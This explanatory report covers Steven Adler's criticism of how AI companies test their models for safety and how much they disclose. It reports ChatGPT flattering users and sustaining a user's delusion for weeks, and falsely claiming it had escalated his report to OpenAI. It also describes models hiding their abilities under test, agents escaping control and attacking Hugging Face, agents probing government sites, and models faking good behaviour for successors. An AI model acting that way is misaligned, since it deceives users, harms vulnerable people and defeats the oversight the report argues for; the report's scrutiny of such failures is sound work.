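# Steven Adler's critiques of AI companies' safety testing and transparency

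## Who is Steven Adler, and what does he say is wrong?

Steven Adler is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from December 2020 to late 2024. He led its product safety work and later its tests of whether models could do seriously harmful things. Since leaving, he has publicly criticized the frontier AI companies, those that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. He mainly argues that the companies test their models too little, that they publish too little about what they find, and that outsiders can't check much of what they do publish.

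### From OpenAI to *Clear-Eyed AI*

Adler studied economics at Brown and computer science at Georgia Tech. According to MATS's profile *Steven Adler*, he was chief of staff at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit for responsible AI practice, before he joined OpenAI. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a May 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said his first job at OpenAI was to work out which uses of its models to allow and how to detect the others. The company had no content policy when he arrived, and its content filter, a classifier that automatically labeled text as acceptable or not, was by his account really inaccurate. Adler adjusted how confident the classifier had to be before it flagged text, then worked on its replacements.

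He then led the deployment of GPT-4 up to the first approvals for early use. After that he moved to the governance team, where he and Rosie Campbell led the work on dangerous capabilities. His last projects were about AI agents and what society would need if anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. The main one was on "personhood credentials", a way for people to prove online that they are real without revealing who they are.

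Adler announced his departure from OpenAI in January 2025, some weeks after leaving. According to Nolan's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (2025), Adler called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and said that no lab had a solution to alignment, the problem of keeping AI working toward human goals. He also described a "really bad equilibrium", in which even a lab that wants to be careful faces rivals who can cut corners to catch up. He said little about testing in the statement. He made his detailed case in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. In April 2025 alone, he used it to call for a minimum testing period for frontier models and for companies to monitor their own internal use of AI.

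### How a test becomes a decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Its designers need a set of tasks, a definition of good performance and a way to judge whether the model achieved it. They also have to decide what surrounding software and tools, which engineers call "scaffolding", to give the model. These choices can change the result considerably. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that GPT-3.5 and sometimes GPT-4 failed tasks because they misplaced brackets in a data format. A little extra software might fix this reliability error and reveal an ability that the raw score didn't reflect.

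The company then compares the result with a threshold. OpenAI sets its thresholds, including one for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, in the Preparedness Framework, its published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does about the results. If a model stays well below the threshold, the company has a reason to release it. If the model crosses the threshold, the company has to decide whether safeguards can reduce the risk enough and, if they can't, whether to hold the model back. In *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast conversation with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, Adler gave the example of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both found that their newest models, without safeguards, could help someone with an ordinary student's background in science do much more harm with biological or chemical weapons. Both companies added protections.

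The company releases the model with a system card, a report on its safety tests and their results. As Adler remembered it, OpenAI reported in the system card for its o3 model that the model gave meaningful help to experts in biology but not yet to ordinary people.

Safety test results depend heavily on how hard the testers push the model. To estimate the worst case, testers use task-specific fine-tuning, which is extra training that makes a model as good as possible at one task. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b to see whether a malicious user could train the model up to the "High" threshold. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and sent the company 17 recommendations. This was an external assessment, meaning that the reviewers did not work for the company. A self-report, by contrast, is a company's own statement about its safety that outsiders cannot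 check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made one when he said that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" around ChatGPT. One fault that had worried people was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT was so sycophantic that it encouraged some users' grand delusions.

### The three claims

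Adler objects to what companies leave out of their safety testing and to how fast they do it. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he argues that companies underestimate the risk by leaving task-specific versions untested. He also says that the time between finishing a model and launching it has shrunk to something like a few days, while some worthwhile tests take weeks. Some known risks get no test at all. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he writes that OpenAI had not run the right tests for sycophancy before ChatGPT went wrong.

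A rule about releases would also fail to cover a company's internal use of a model. Adler told Frazier that the riskiest moment may come before the public sees a model, when the company's own engineers first use it to write code. That code may include the security software that is supposed to contain the model. If tests are required only before release, a company can delay both the tests and the release while it keeps using the model internally.

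Adler's complaint about what companies publish is mostly that it lacks detail. Companies rarely describe their scaffolding well enough for a reader to tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a weak set-up. They also don't say in advance how robust they think their safeguards are, so when somebody gets round one, an outsider can't tell whether the company had foreseen this and accepted it or had made a mistake.

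Even with more detail, readers would still have to take the company's word. In a 2025 *New York Times* essay, quoted in Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*, Adler wrote that he had "major questions" about whether OpenAI had fixed the mental health problems Altman spoke of. A 2026 issue of his newsletter, listed in Reletter's *Clear-Eyed AI*, is titled *Don't let OpenAI grade its own homework*.

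Outside review is only a partial remedy if the company decides what the reviewers may examine. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI invited researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. But Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had set the terms, limited the review to roughly a week of events and allowed the reviewers only a few days in its offices. Adler wrote in the title of his essay on the investigation that it "leaves major questions unanswered" (Roots of Progress Institute, *Steven Adler*). He told Frazier that the goal is a system in which people can trust that a model is safe even if they distrust its developer.

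### Why good intentions do not settle it

Adler's argument doesn't depend on the people who run these companies being reckless. He calls their situation "regretful racing". Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but it controls only its own pace. If it stops to solve a safety problem, a less careful rival may catch up or jump ahead, and it would then lose its revenue and its say over how the technology develops, so it reluctantly keeps racing. Adler applies the same reasoning to the United States and China.

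How hard this is to fix depends on what the companies want, and Adler's phrase covers two different cases. In the first, every company would honestly slow down if it knew the others were doing so, and a reliable way to verify each other's conduct might be enough. In the second, a company would still be tempted to push ahead while the others held back, because the reward for getting there alone is so large. Verification would then expose cheating without removing the temptation, so an agreement would also need penalties. Adler seems aware of this. He wants treaties with verifiable safeguards, and he also looks for ways to make cheating less rewarding. His example is the understanding between the United States and China to keep AI out of nuclear command, which he thinks was easy to reach because neither side had much to gain from breaking it.

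Adler saw a smaller version of this problem at OpenAI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when another developer allowed some use of its model without a particular guardrail, this counted as a meaningful consideration in OpenAI's decision about whether to allow it too. Any company can reason that one more supplier adds little harm if the product is already available elsewhere. When they all reason this way, the common standard falls even though nobody has decided to lower it.

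Anthropic has promoted a more hopeful idea, a "race to the top" in which a leading developer makes safety a selling point and its rivals have to match it. In *Don't rely on a race to the top*, Adler agrees that customers dislike unreliable models and that their complaints get problems fixed. But he doubts that such pressure reaches every company that matters, or reaches it in time. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. A company that is losing badly may also take bigger gambles instead of dropping out. Adler wants to "lift up the floor" with minimum practices that bind everyone.

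Regretful racing explains well why a company would skip slow or expensive tests. It explains much less well why a company would skip a nearly free one, such as the sycophancy test that Adler later ran himself for about 20 cents. Some of these cases may be due to inattention, but Adler also points to a less innocent incentive, that a company may be better off not knowing what a test would show.

Adler told Frazier that "quite a lot of untruth can hide" in the statement that there is no evidence of something, especially when the party making it has no incentive to produce the evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that safe models always pass their tests. If the company runs no test, the estimate stays at 20 percent. If the model passes a test that catches only 10 percent of dangerous models, the estimate falls to about 18 percent.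 If the test catches 90 percent of them, a pass lowers the estimate to about 2 percent. The company can truthfully say in all three cases that it has no evidence of danger, but the statement should reassure people much only in the third.

By the same arithmetic, a missing test does not raise the figure either, so a critic can't treat it as proof of harm. Frazier made a similar point. He thinks much AI regulation rests on "vibes", and he wants data on costs and benefits before legislators ban anything. Adler agreed that too few people are gathering evidence, and he praised researchers at Anthropic who had deliberately given a model a hidden objective to see whether anyone could discover it. The argument is strongest as a case for running the tests, and it is not evidence of what the results would be.

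### The crash-test comparison

Adler likes to explain these problems by comparing AI testing to car testing. The United States has fairly standard car safety tests, he says, such as driving a car into a wall at 35 miles per hour. If each manufacturer could choose its own speed, one that feared the result might run the test at 10 miles per hour and report no problems. Another might say that a rollover test was unnecessary because it had no evidence its car could roll over. He thinks AI companies do something close to both.

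Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that he would be surprised to learn that Toyota, Honda and Ford had each built very different crash-dummy tests and reported slightly different things, though he admitted he didn't know much about the industry. He describes roughly that situation for AI models. The comparison fits when it comes to who sets the difficulty of the test and whether buyers can compare the results.

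Adler says the comparison between AI and cars fails in two ways, both of which make the AI case look worse. An unsafe car, he says, mainly endangers its buyer, while an AI product has hundreds of millions of weekly users and affects many people who never use it. This understates the danger of unsafe cars, which also threaten pedestrians. He also says that a carmaker driving an untested prototype around its own lot risks little beyond the lot, whereas a model used inside an AI company could do damage anywhere if it escaped.

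AI models also differ from cars in ways that make his demand harder to meet. Engineers understand what a crash test measures, and the car leaves the factory much as they tested it. Outside developers can add scaffolding to an AI model or train it further after release, so its most capable version may not exist yet when it is tested. Some models can also recognise a test and hide their abilities, as Adler notes in his *New York Times* essay, reprinted as *Moral hazard*. A common standard for AI would therefore need regular revision, and a pass would mean less than it does for a car.

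### What he is in a position to know

Adler has first-hand knowledge of a good deal of what happened at OpenAI up to 2024. He ran some of the processes he now criticises and saw how a competitor's decision affected internal discussions. His knowledge was still limited, because he worked on the Preparedness Framework from the governance team and never belonged to the preparedness team. He is careful to say when his information is secondhand, as with the quarrel that led a group of colleagues to leave and found Anthropic.

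His evidence for what has happened since comes largely from public documents, press reports and experiments that anyone could run. This matters most for the claim that companies test too little, because outsiders can't distinguish a test that a company never ran from one it ran but didn't disclose. Adler therefore writes that it is "not clear" from the published reports that OpenAI is following through on its commitment to task-specific fine-tuning. Later insiders can fill some of the gap. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) describes an employee who left more recently and blamed the company's fast-paced culture for raising the risk of failures, but this account doesn't confirm that any particular test was missing.

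In 2025 Adler was one of twelve former OpenAI employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that its nonprofit should keep control. That may affect how readers weigh his criticism, but he doesn't oppose everything the AI companies do. He calls OpenAI's commitment on fine-tuning "truly laudable", though he complains that the company may not be keeping it. He credits Anthropic with never having claimed, as far as he knows, that a race to the top would be enough. He holds up both companies' tests related to biological and chemical weapons as an example for other developers, and he finds OpenAI's result more believable because the company had no interest in admitting it. He expects that many of the developers now catching up with these two will not put the resources into such tests at all.

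## Do companies test the right things, for long enough?

### Testing the strongest version

A general model can do badly on a test of a skill such as bioweapon design for several reasons. It may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but refuse to give it because the company trained it to refuse. It may also have most of what the task needs but use it clumsily, because its training covered thousands of other tasks and never rewarded the particular steps this one requires. Someone with enough access could train away the refusals and the clumsiness. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the model lacks the knowledge, and even then further training can sometimes supply it.

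Task-specific fine-tuning tests how dangerous a model could become with extra training. Testers train a copy of the model on specialist material, for example in virology, and then give the copy the same dangerous capability evaluation as the original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worries about any model that scores above 60 percent. The general model scores 35 percent and the specially trained copy scores 65 percent. If the company had tested only the general model, it would have reported a margin of 25 points, which anyone able to do the extra training could eliminate.

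Adler's 2025 review of the companies' published reports, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, found that only OpenAI had committed to doing this. In an article that April on how far OpenAI had kept the commitment, the Financial Times said the company had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model and had never reported how newer ones such as o1 and o3-mini would score after the same treatment (excerpted in Goldbach, 2025). The work takes considerable resources, which may be part of the reason. Adler told the newspaper that if OpenAI wasn't keeping its commitment, "the public deserves to know".

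In a reply to Adler's review, a former colleague posting as Daniel recalled a warning he gave in 2022, when their team was starting work on dangerous capability tests. He had said the effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. He wrote that everyone agreed it would, and settled for weaker methods in the meantime. Almost three years later, fine-tuning still wasn't the norm. "Worse than useless" seems too strong for a test that catches some dangers, but it is fair if people mistake a weak test for a strong one.

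Another commenter mentioned the scaffolding that outsiders add to a model after release. The person who replied agreed, but added that companies sometimes already have specialized versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. Not testing them is harder to excuse, since the company has already paid for the training.

A better argument for skipping this testing is that hardly anyone could make the dangerous version if a company keeps a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own servers and doesn't let customers train it on pathogens. OpenAI's current policy fits this reasoning. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse. The April 2025 revision kept the requirement only for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release.

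Adler objected mainly to how OpenAI made the change. He complained that the company had left it out of its list of revisions and was quietly reducing its safety commitments. He accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, and he thought dropping a promise was better than keeping it on paper and ignoring it. But he wanted OpenAI to admit that it had reduced its commitments.

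The narrower rule also assumes that no one will steal the weights, but someone might. A specially trained copy of today's model gives a rough preview of what a later general model may do without special training. These are reasons to test closed models too, though testing open-weight models is more urgent because anyone can start training them on the day of release.

When that case arose, OpenAI did run the tests. In an August 2025 study of its open-weight gpt-oss models, researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on tasks related to biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises in a coding environment. The trained versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, they may have been slightly more capable than other developers' open models.

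OpenAI has published fine-tuned results for a current model since Adler's review. But the researchers used o3 only for comparison and didn't give it the same training, so how much that training would have raised o3's score is unknown. Such missing results matter most for a model that scores slightly below a threshold. If a company already treats a model as "High" and has added protections, a higher score after fine-tuning would change little until the model nears the next threshold.

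### The flattery that the tests missed

Fine-tuning tests examine what a model could do if someone misused it, but the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 behaved badly with ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

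OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who tried the model by hand said its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The company launched the update anyway, which it later described as the wrong call. It pushed out a partial fix that Sunday night and restored the previous version over the following day or so.

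The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judged the results partly by users' thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback it had just used as a reward in training. If people like flattery, a more flattering model scores better in both training and the test, so the flattery looks like an improvement. Running the test for longer or on more users wouldn't have helped much.

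Adler welcomed OpenAI's admission that it had no tests for whether a model defers to users, and hoped it would now write a test for every goal in the Model Spec. The test he ran was publicly available, cost 20 cents, and took him about an hour. In such tests, the tester usually asks the same question many times and changes only what the user claims to believe. If the answers change with the user's opinion, the model is deferring to the user.

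The software developer Simon Willison (2025) instead thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting automated tests and A/B results ahead of the judgment of people who had tried the model. OpenAI's account supports both criticisms. Managers had to weigh a few testers' unease against good results, and a bad sycophancy score would have made that unease much harder to dismiss. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

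It is less clear whether a test would have been enough. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* Adler himself asked what OpenAI's tests would have shown if it had run them. He then tested ChatGPT's sycophancy, called the results "extremely weird", and concluded, "We're a long way from making AI behave." His findings weaken any suggestion that one cheap test would have prevented the whole episode, though they hardly excuse not running it.

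Tests made of single questions can also miss faults that build up slowly. Some of the worst cases, such as that of the ChatGPT user Allan Brooks, grew out of conversations that lasted for weeks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related problem with a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited use by OpenAI's own staff revealed kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not caught, and the company paused access. Each step the model took could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation is most useful when it resembles real use, including its length, and it used the incidents to build new tests. The equivalent for ChatGPT would be long, wandering conversations, which take much more time and money to test properly than single questions do.

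### From months to days

Better tests generally take more time, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had reduced the time it allowed for testing. Staff and outside testers said they had only days to evaluate the newest models, when they used to have months. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months, and one person who tested it said they found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and that automation had made its testing more efficient.

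Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that already exist, but it helps less when someone has to invent a test or train a special version of the model before testing can begin. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects what companies have disclosed about their schedules. For example, Apollo, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. Google, by contrast, had given outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk.

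A company can spend longer testing a model than outsiders do, since its own staff can begin on earlier versions while training continues. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI did this, and OpenAI said the versions it tested were basically identical to the ones it launched. If that is right, a gap of a few days between the finished model and the launch is less alarming than it sounds. But readers need to know how much the model changed after the last serious test, and they can't learn that from the launch date.

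### A minimum testing period

Five days after the Financial Times article, Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI. He wrote that "when rushing wins, we all lose" and that safety shouldn't put a company behind its competitors.

Suppose two companies finish equally good models on the same day, and four weeks of useful testing remain. If only one of them does the tests, the other has the market to itself for those four weeks. If a rule makes both wait four weeks, neither can launch sooner by skipping the tests. A company that finishes two weeks ahead of the other still launches two weeks ahead, so the rule removes only the advantage gained by skipping tests.

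A testing requirement has to bind every company, including foreign ones, that is close enough to the lead to benefit from the others' delay. It can exempt small developers, because their haste doesn't pressure the leaders. A July 2026 letter about slowing AI development, which Fortune (2026) described, similarly asked for the same rules for every company at the same time and a way to verify the slowdown.

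The length of the testing period should depend on the slowest test that regulators think is worth requiring. Twenty business days might be plenty for a set of automated questions but too short to gather data, fine-tune a model, test it and have outsiders examine the result. A fixed number would also become outdated if testing became quicker or models became harder to test.

However, a company that would rather not know what a test would show could wait four weeks without testing its model and then release it. The rule removes the commercial reward for rushing, but it would need a list of required tests to address the incentive to avoid finding out.

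The GPT-4o episode involved an update to an existing model, one of several that OpenAI had made in a year, so a rule that applied only to new models would have missed it. Extending the rule to every update could delay urgent repairs. OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o within days, which a mandatory one-month wait would have prevented. A workable rule would probably need an exception for going back to a version that has already passed, and some measure of how large a change requires a new testing period.

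### Risk before release

Adler raises a more basic objection, that testing a model at release is too late if the company is already using it internally. For the same reason, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends putting more emphasis on other policies, such as earlier testing and better forecasts of what a model will be able to do, rather than on more testing just before release.

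*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on AI Futures Notes, goes further and argues that delay can add to the danger. Suppose a company uses a model to automate its own research before releasing it to the public. The model helps build a stronger successor, and if it has goals its developers didn't intend, it may pass them on. By the time anyone tests the successor for release, it may be able to fake good behavior, and the company will be under great pressure to launch. Meanwhile, outsiders who might have noticed the problem or prepared for it have seen only older models. The post's example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company had been using internally for four months without releasing it. The post recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

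The author is tentative about this and concedes that delay probably reduces the near-term risk that people will misuse a model for weapons or cyberattacks, the danger behind much of Adler's case for testing. The author also concedes that early release lets competitors use the model to speed up their own research. The disagreement depends partly on which risk comes first. A month's delay gives a month of protection against someone who would use the model to make a pathogen. But it may also widen the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about, which matters more if the worry is an AI that shapes its own successors.

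The objection is weaker against Adler's proposed four-week minimum than against an open-ended hold, because four weeks is a much shorter delay than the four months in the Mythos example. It would be stronger if models began to improve greatly within a single month.

One remedy is to require the main tests earlier, before a company gives its own staff wide use of a model. Adler proposes that companies monitor their internal AI use, which would cover what those tests miss. The Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety*, a podcast interview with him, also discusses audits before a company trains a superintelligent model. But even tests before internal use come too late for some dangers. The attack on Hugging Face happened during safety testing, so testers also need a secure place to work before they begin.

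### A voluntary month and two pauses

By the summer of 2026, testers were struggling with the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing, just as models' abilities were becoming harder to measure, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). More time for testing would help with the pace, but not with the cost of computing.

The US government settled on a review a little like Adler's idea. According to R&D World, a federal order creates a "voluntary framework" that asks developers to give the government access to certain models for "up to 30 days", down from 90, before they release them to other trusted partners. Adler wants a minimum period, but the order sets a maximum. Companies can also decline, so the order does little to protect a careful developer from a hasty one. Potarazu, in an opinion piece for The American Bazaar, doubts that the number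 of days is the central question. He argues that a 30-day review risks becoming a symbolic gesture without expertise and sound methods. The GPT-4o failure partly supports him, because OpenAI lacked the right measurement, though experts with good methods still need time to use them.

OpenAI has also voluntarily stopped work before the release stage. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in August, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. In late September it paused training again after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after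 agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need further pauses.

On November 30 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on TechCrunch, recounts that OpenAI said it had paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a significant competitive disadvantage. If so, the pause came early enough to cover the risks that a check at release would miss, but OpenAI chose when it began and what would end it.

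OpenAI mentions the same disadvantage of waiting that Adler wants to remove. Altman and Brockman now argue, much as Adler did in April 2025, that common standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. They don't mention any role for government in their proposal, though, and they haven't explained who would enforce the standards against a company that preferred to keep going.

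## What do companies publish, and can outsiders check it?

### Models without a system card

Outsiders learn how a company tested a model mostly by reading the model's system card, if there is one. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without one. The company told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get its own card. Adler told TechCrunch that the industry's transparency commitments were voluntary, so each company could decide whether and when to publish.

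OpenAI's reason applies better to some tests than to others. If a company has already tested a more capable model for help with biological weapons, testing a weaker one adds little. But a system card also covers how easily users can talk a model out of its safety rules, and a less capable model can be worse at resisting such attempts. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, it put some of the model's scores on a new web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 against human testers' attempts to get round its rules, but only 0.23 on a harder academic set of such attempts, worse than o3 and GPT-4o mini. Developers could have used that second figure a month earlier, when they began building products on the model.

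A company can also treat an updated model as one it has already tested. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes Google's February 2026 update to the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that Google had run additional ones, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. Google may well have run the tests, but during that week users had no evidence of them beyond the spokesperson's statement.

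Since the GPT-4.1 dispute, California and New York have passed laws that require frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but the companies still verify their own compliance. Meanwhile, voluntary safety pledges have weakened, according to a Future of Life Institute report covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Publishing a safety report at least lets critics compare it with the company's own commitments. In the introduction to its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards for the model's "High" cybersecurity rating. On page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its Preparedness Framework, whose wording it called ambiguous. Adler and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording wasn't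 ambiguous. Anyone can read the two documents and judge for themselves, which nobody could have done for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. But as Gallagher points out, no independent body could settle the argument before the model shipped.

### A million words with ChatGPT

System cards describe tests, but normally only the user and the company know what a model does in a private conversation afterwards. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, let Adler read the whole transcript of one such conversation. Over about three weeks in 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Brooks stopped believing ChatGPT's claims with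 the help of a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini.

Adler ran ChatGPT's messages through classifiers that OpenAI had built with MIT and released publicly. *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, by Landymore, reports that the classifiers flagged more than 85 percent of the messages he tested for "unwavering agreement" with the user and more than 90 percent for affirming the user's "uniqueness". So OpenAI had tools that could detect this behavior, but Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

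Later reporting fits this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, found that OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

When Brooks realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report itself. It replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". A few hours later it claimed to have submitted several critical flags. ChatGPT could not do this, and it could not detect whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and still found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added such a feature. It hadn't, but a user without his contacts would have had no good way to find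 out.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, his newsletter post on the case, Adler recounts that Brooks first reached an automated screener, then got a personal reply about how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He answered that he was making "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for the safety or legal team. In the next message, support explained that chatbots sometimes make things up and encouraged him to give bad responses a thumbs down.

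OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, with advice from mental health experts, and had started encouraging users to take breaks during long sessions.

Brooks's case is extreme, but it proves that ChatGPT could keep up a delusion for weeks and then invent a safety report, and that a detailed complaint could go through two rounds of support without anyone understanding it. One case can't show how often any of this happens, or what would have happened to Brooks without ChatGPT.

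I would be wary of the classifier percentages for a different reason. 

The 85 percent flag rate for Brooks's chats isn't enough to show whether OpenAI could have picked him out from hundreds of millions of other users, because that depends on how often the same classifiers flag ordinary conversations. If they also flag 80 percent of the messages in a chat about holiday plans, a rate of 85 percent barely stands out. If they flag only 5 percent, a simple automatic rule would have found Brooks within days.

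Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Across 391,562 messages, they found markers of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages, so the flattery in Brooks's transcript was not unique to him. But they kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, and they recruited partly from widely reported cases, which may include Brooks. The study therefore can't show how common such spirals are, or how much chatbots flatter users who aren't in one. OpenAI could measure both from the conversations it has.

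### "Prove it"

On October 14, 2025, shortly after Adler published his analysis, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues associated with ChatGPT and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler replied two weeks later in his essay for The New York Times.

He had dealt with the same question at OpenAI in 2021. A customer was using its model to run a text-based role-playing game, and one analysis found that more than 30 percent of players' conversations were explicitly sexual. Some involved children or violent abductions, and sometimes the AI had started it. OpenAI eventually banned erotic uses. Adler doesn't object to erotica as such, but he worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, especially users who already seemed to be struggling. If OpenAI had good reason to think this danger had passed, he wrote, "it should show its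 work", or more bluntly, "Prove it" (both quoted by Tangermann, in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*).

Adler proposed that OpenAI publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other kinds of safety data. In an earlier newsletter post, quoted by Raicu in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, he had warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish materials that "reflect positively upon the company". A fixed schedule would make it harder for a company to publish only in good months, because everyone could see when it skipped a report.

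### What 0.07 percent means

The day before the essay appeared, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimated that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07 percent is about 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million. Some people belong to more than one group, so the three figures can't be added to get a total.

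Adler called the disclosure a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI hadn't compared the rates with those of earlier months. Without that comparison, readers couldn't tell whether 560,000 was an improvement from, say, 800,000 in August or an increase from 400,000.

Even two figures would mislead if the detection method had changed in between or made many mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives, but it gave no error rates. Errors can have a large effect on the count when the condition is rare. Suppose, with invented error rates, that 400,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania and the detector catches 80 percent of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.03 percent of the other 799.6 million users, that adds about 240,000, bringing the total to 560,000. A detector with no false positives that misses 30 percent of real cases would flag the same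 number if 800,000 users showed signs.

If OpenAI improved the first detector so that it wrongly flagged 0.01 percent instead of 0.03 percent, the total would fall from 560,000 to about 400,000, but nobody would be better off. OpenAI may have corrected its estimates for such errors, but readers can't check the correction without the error rates. Michigan Public (2026) printed the 0.07 percent figure with a note that NPR couldn't independently verify it.

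Earlier rates wouldn't fully answer Adler's question either. People become manic or suicidal for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and many of them would keep using it even if it handled every such conversation perfectly. ChatGPT's responses to them are a better measure of what OpenAI has fixed, and the company did publish comparisons with past responses.

For conversations related to psychosis, mania and similar problems, OpenAI reported three:

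| Measure | Compared with | Reported change | Fall in bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired responses | 39% |
| Estimate from real ChatGPT traffic | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% fewer responses short of the desired behavior | 65% |
| Automated test on difficult conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | Compliance up from 27% to 92% | 89% |

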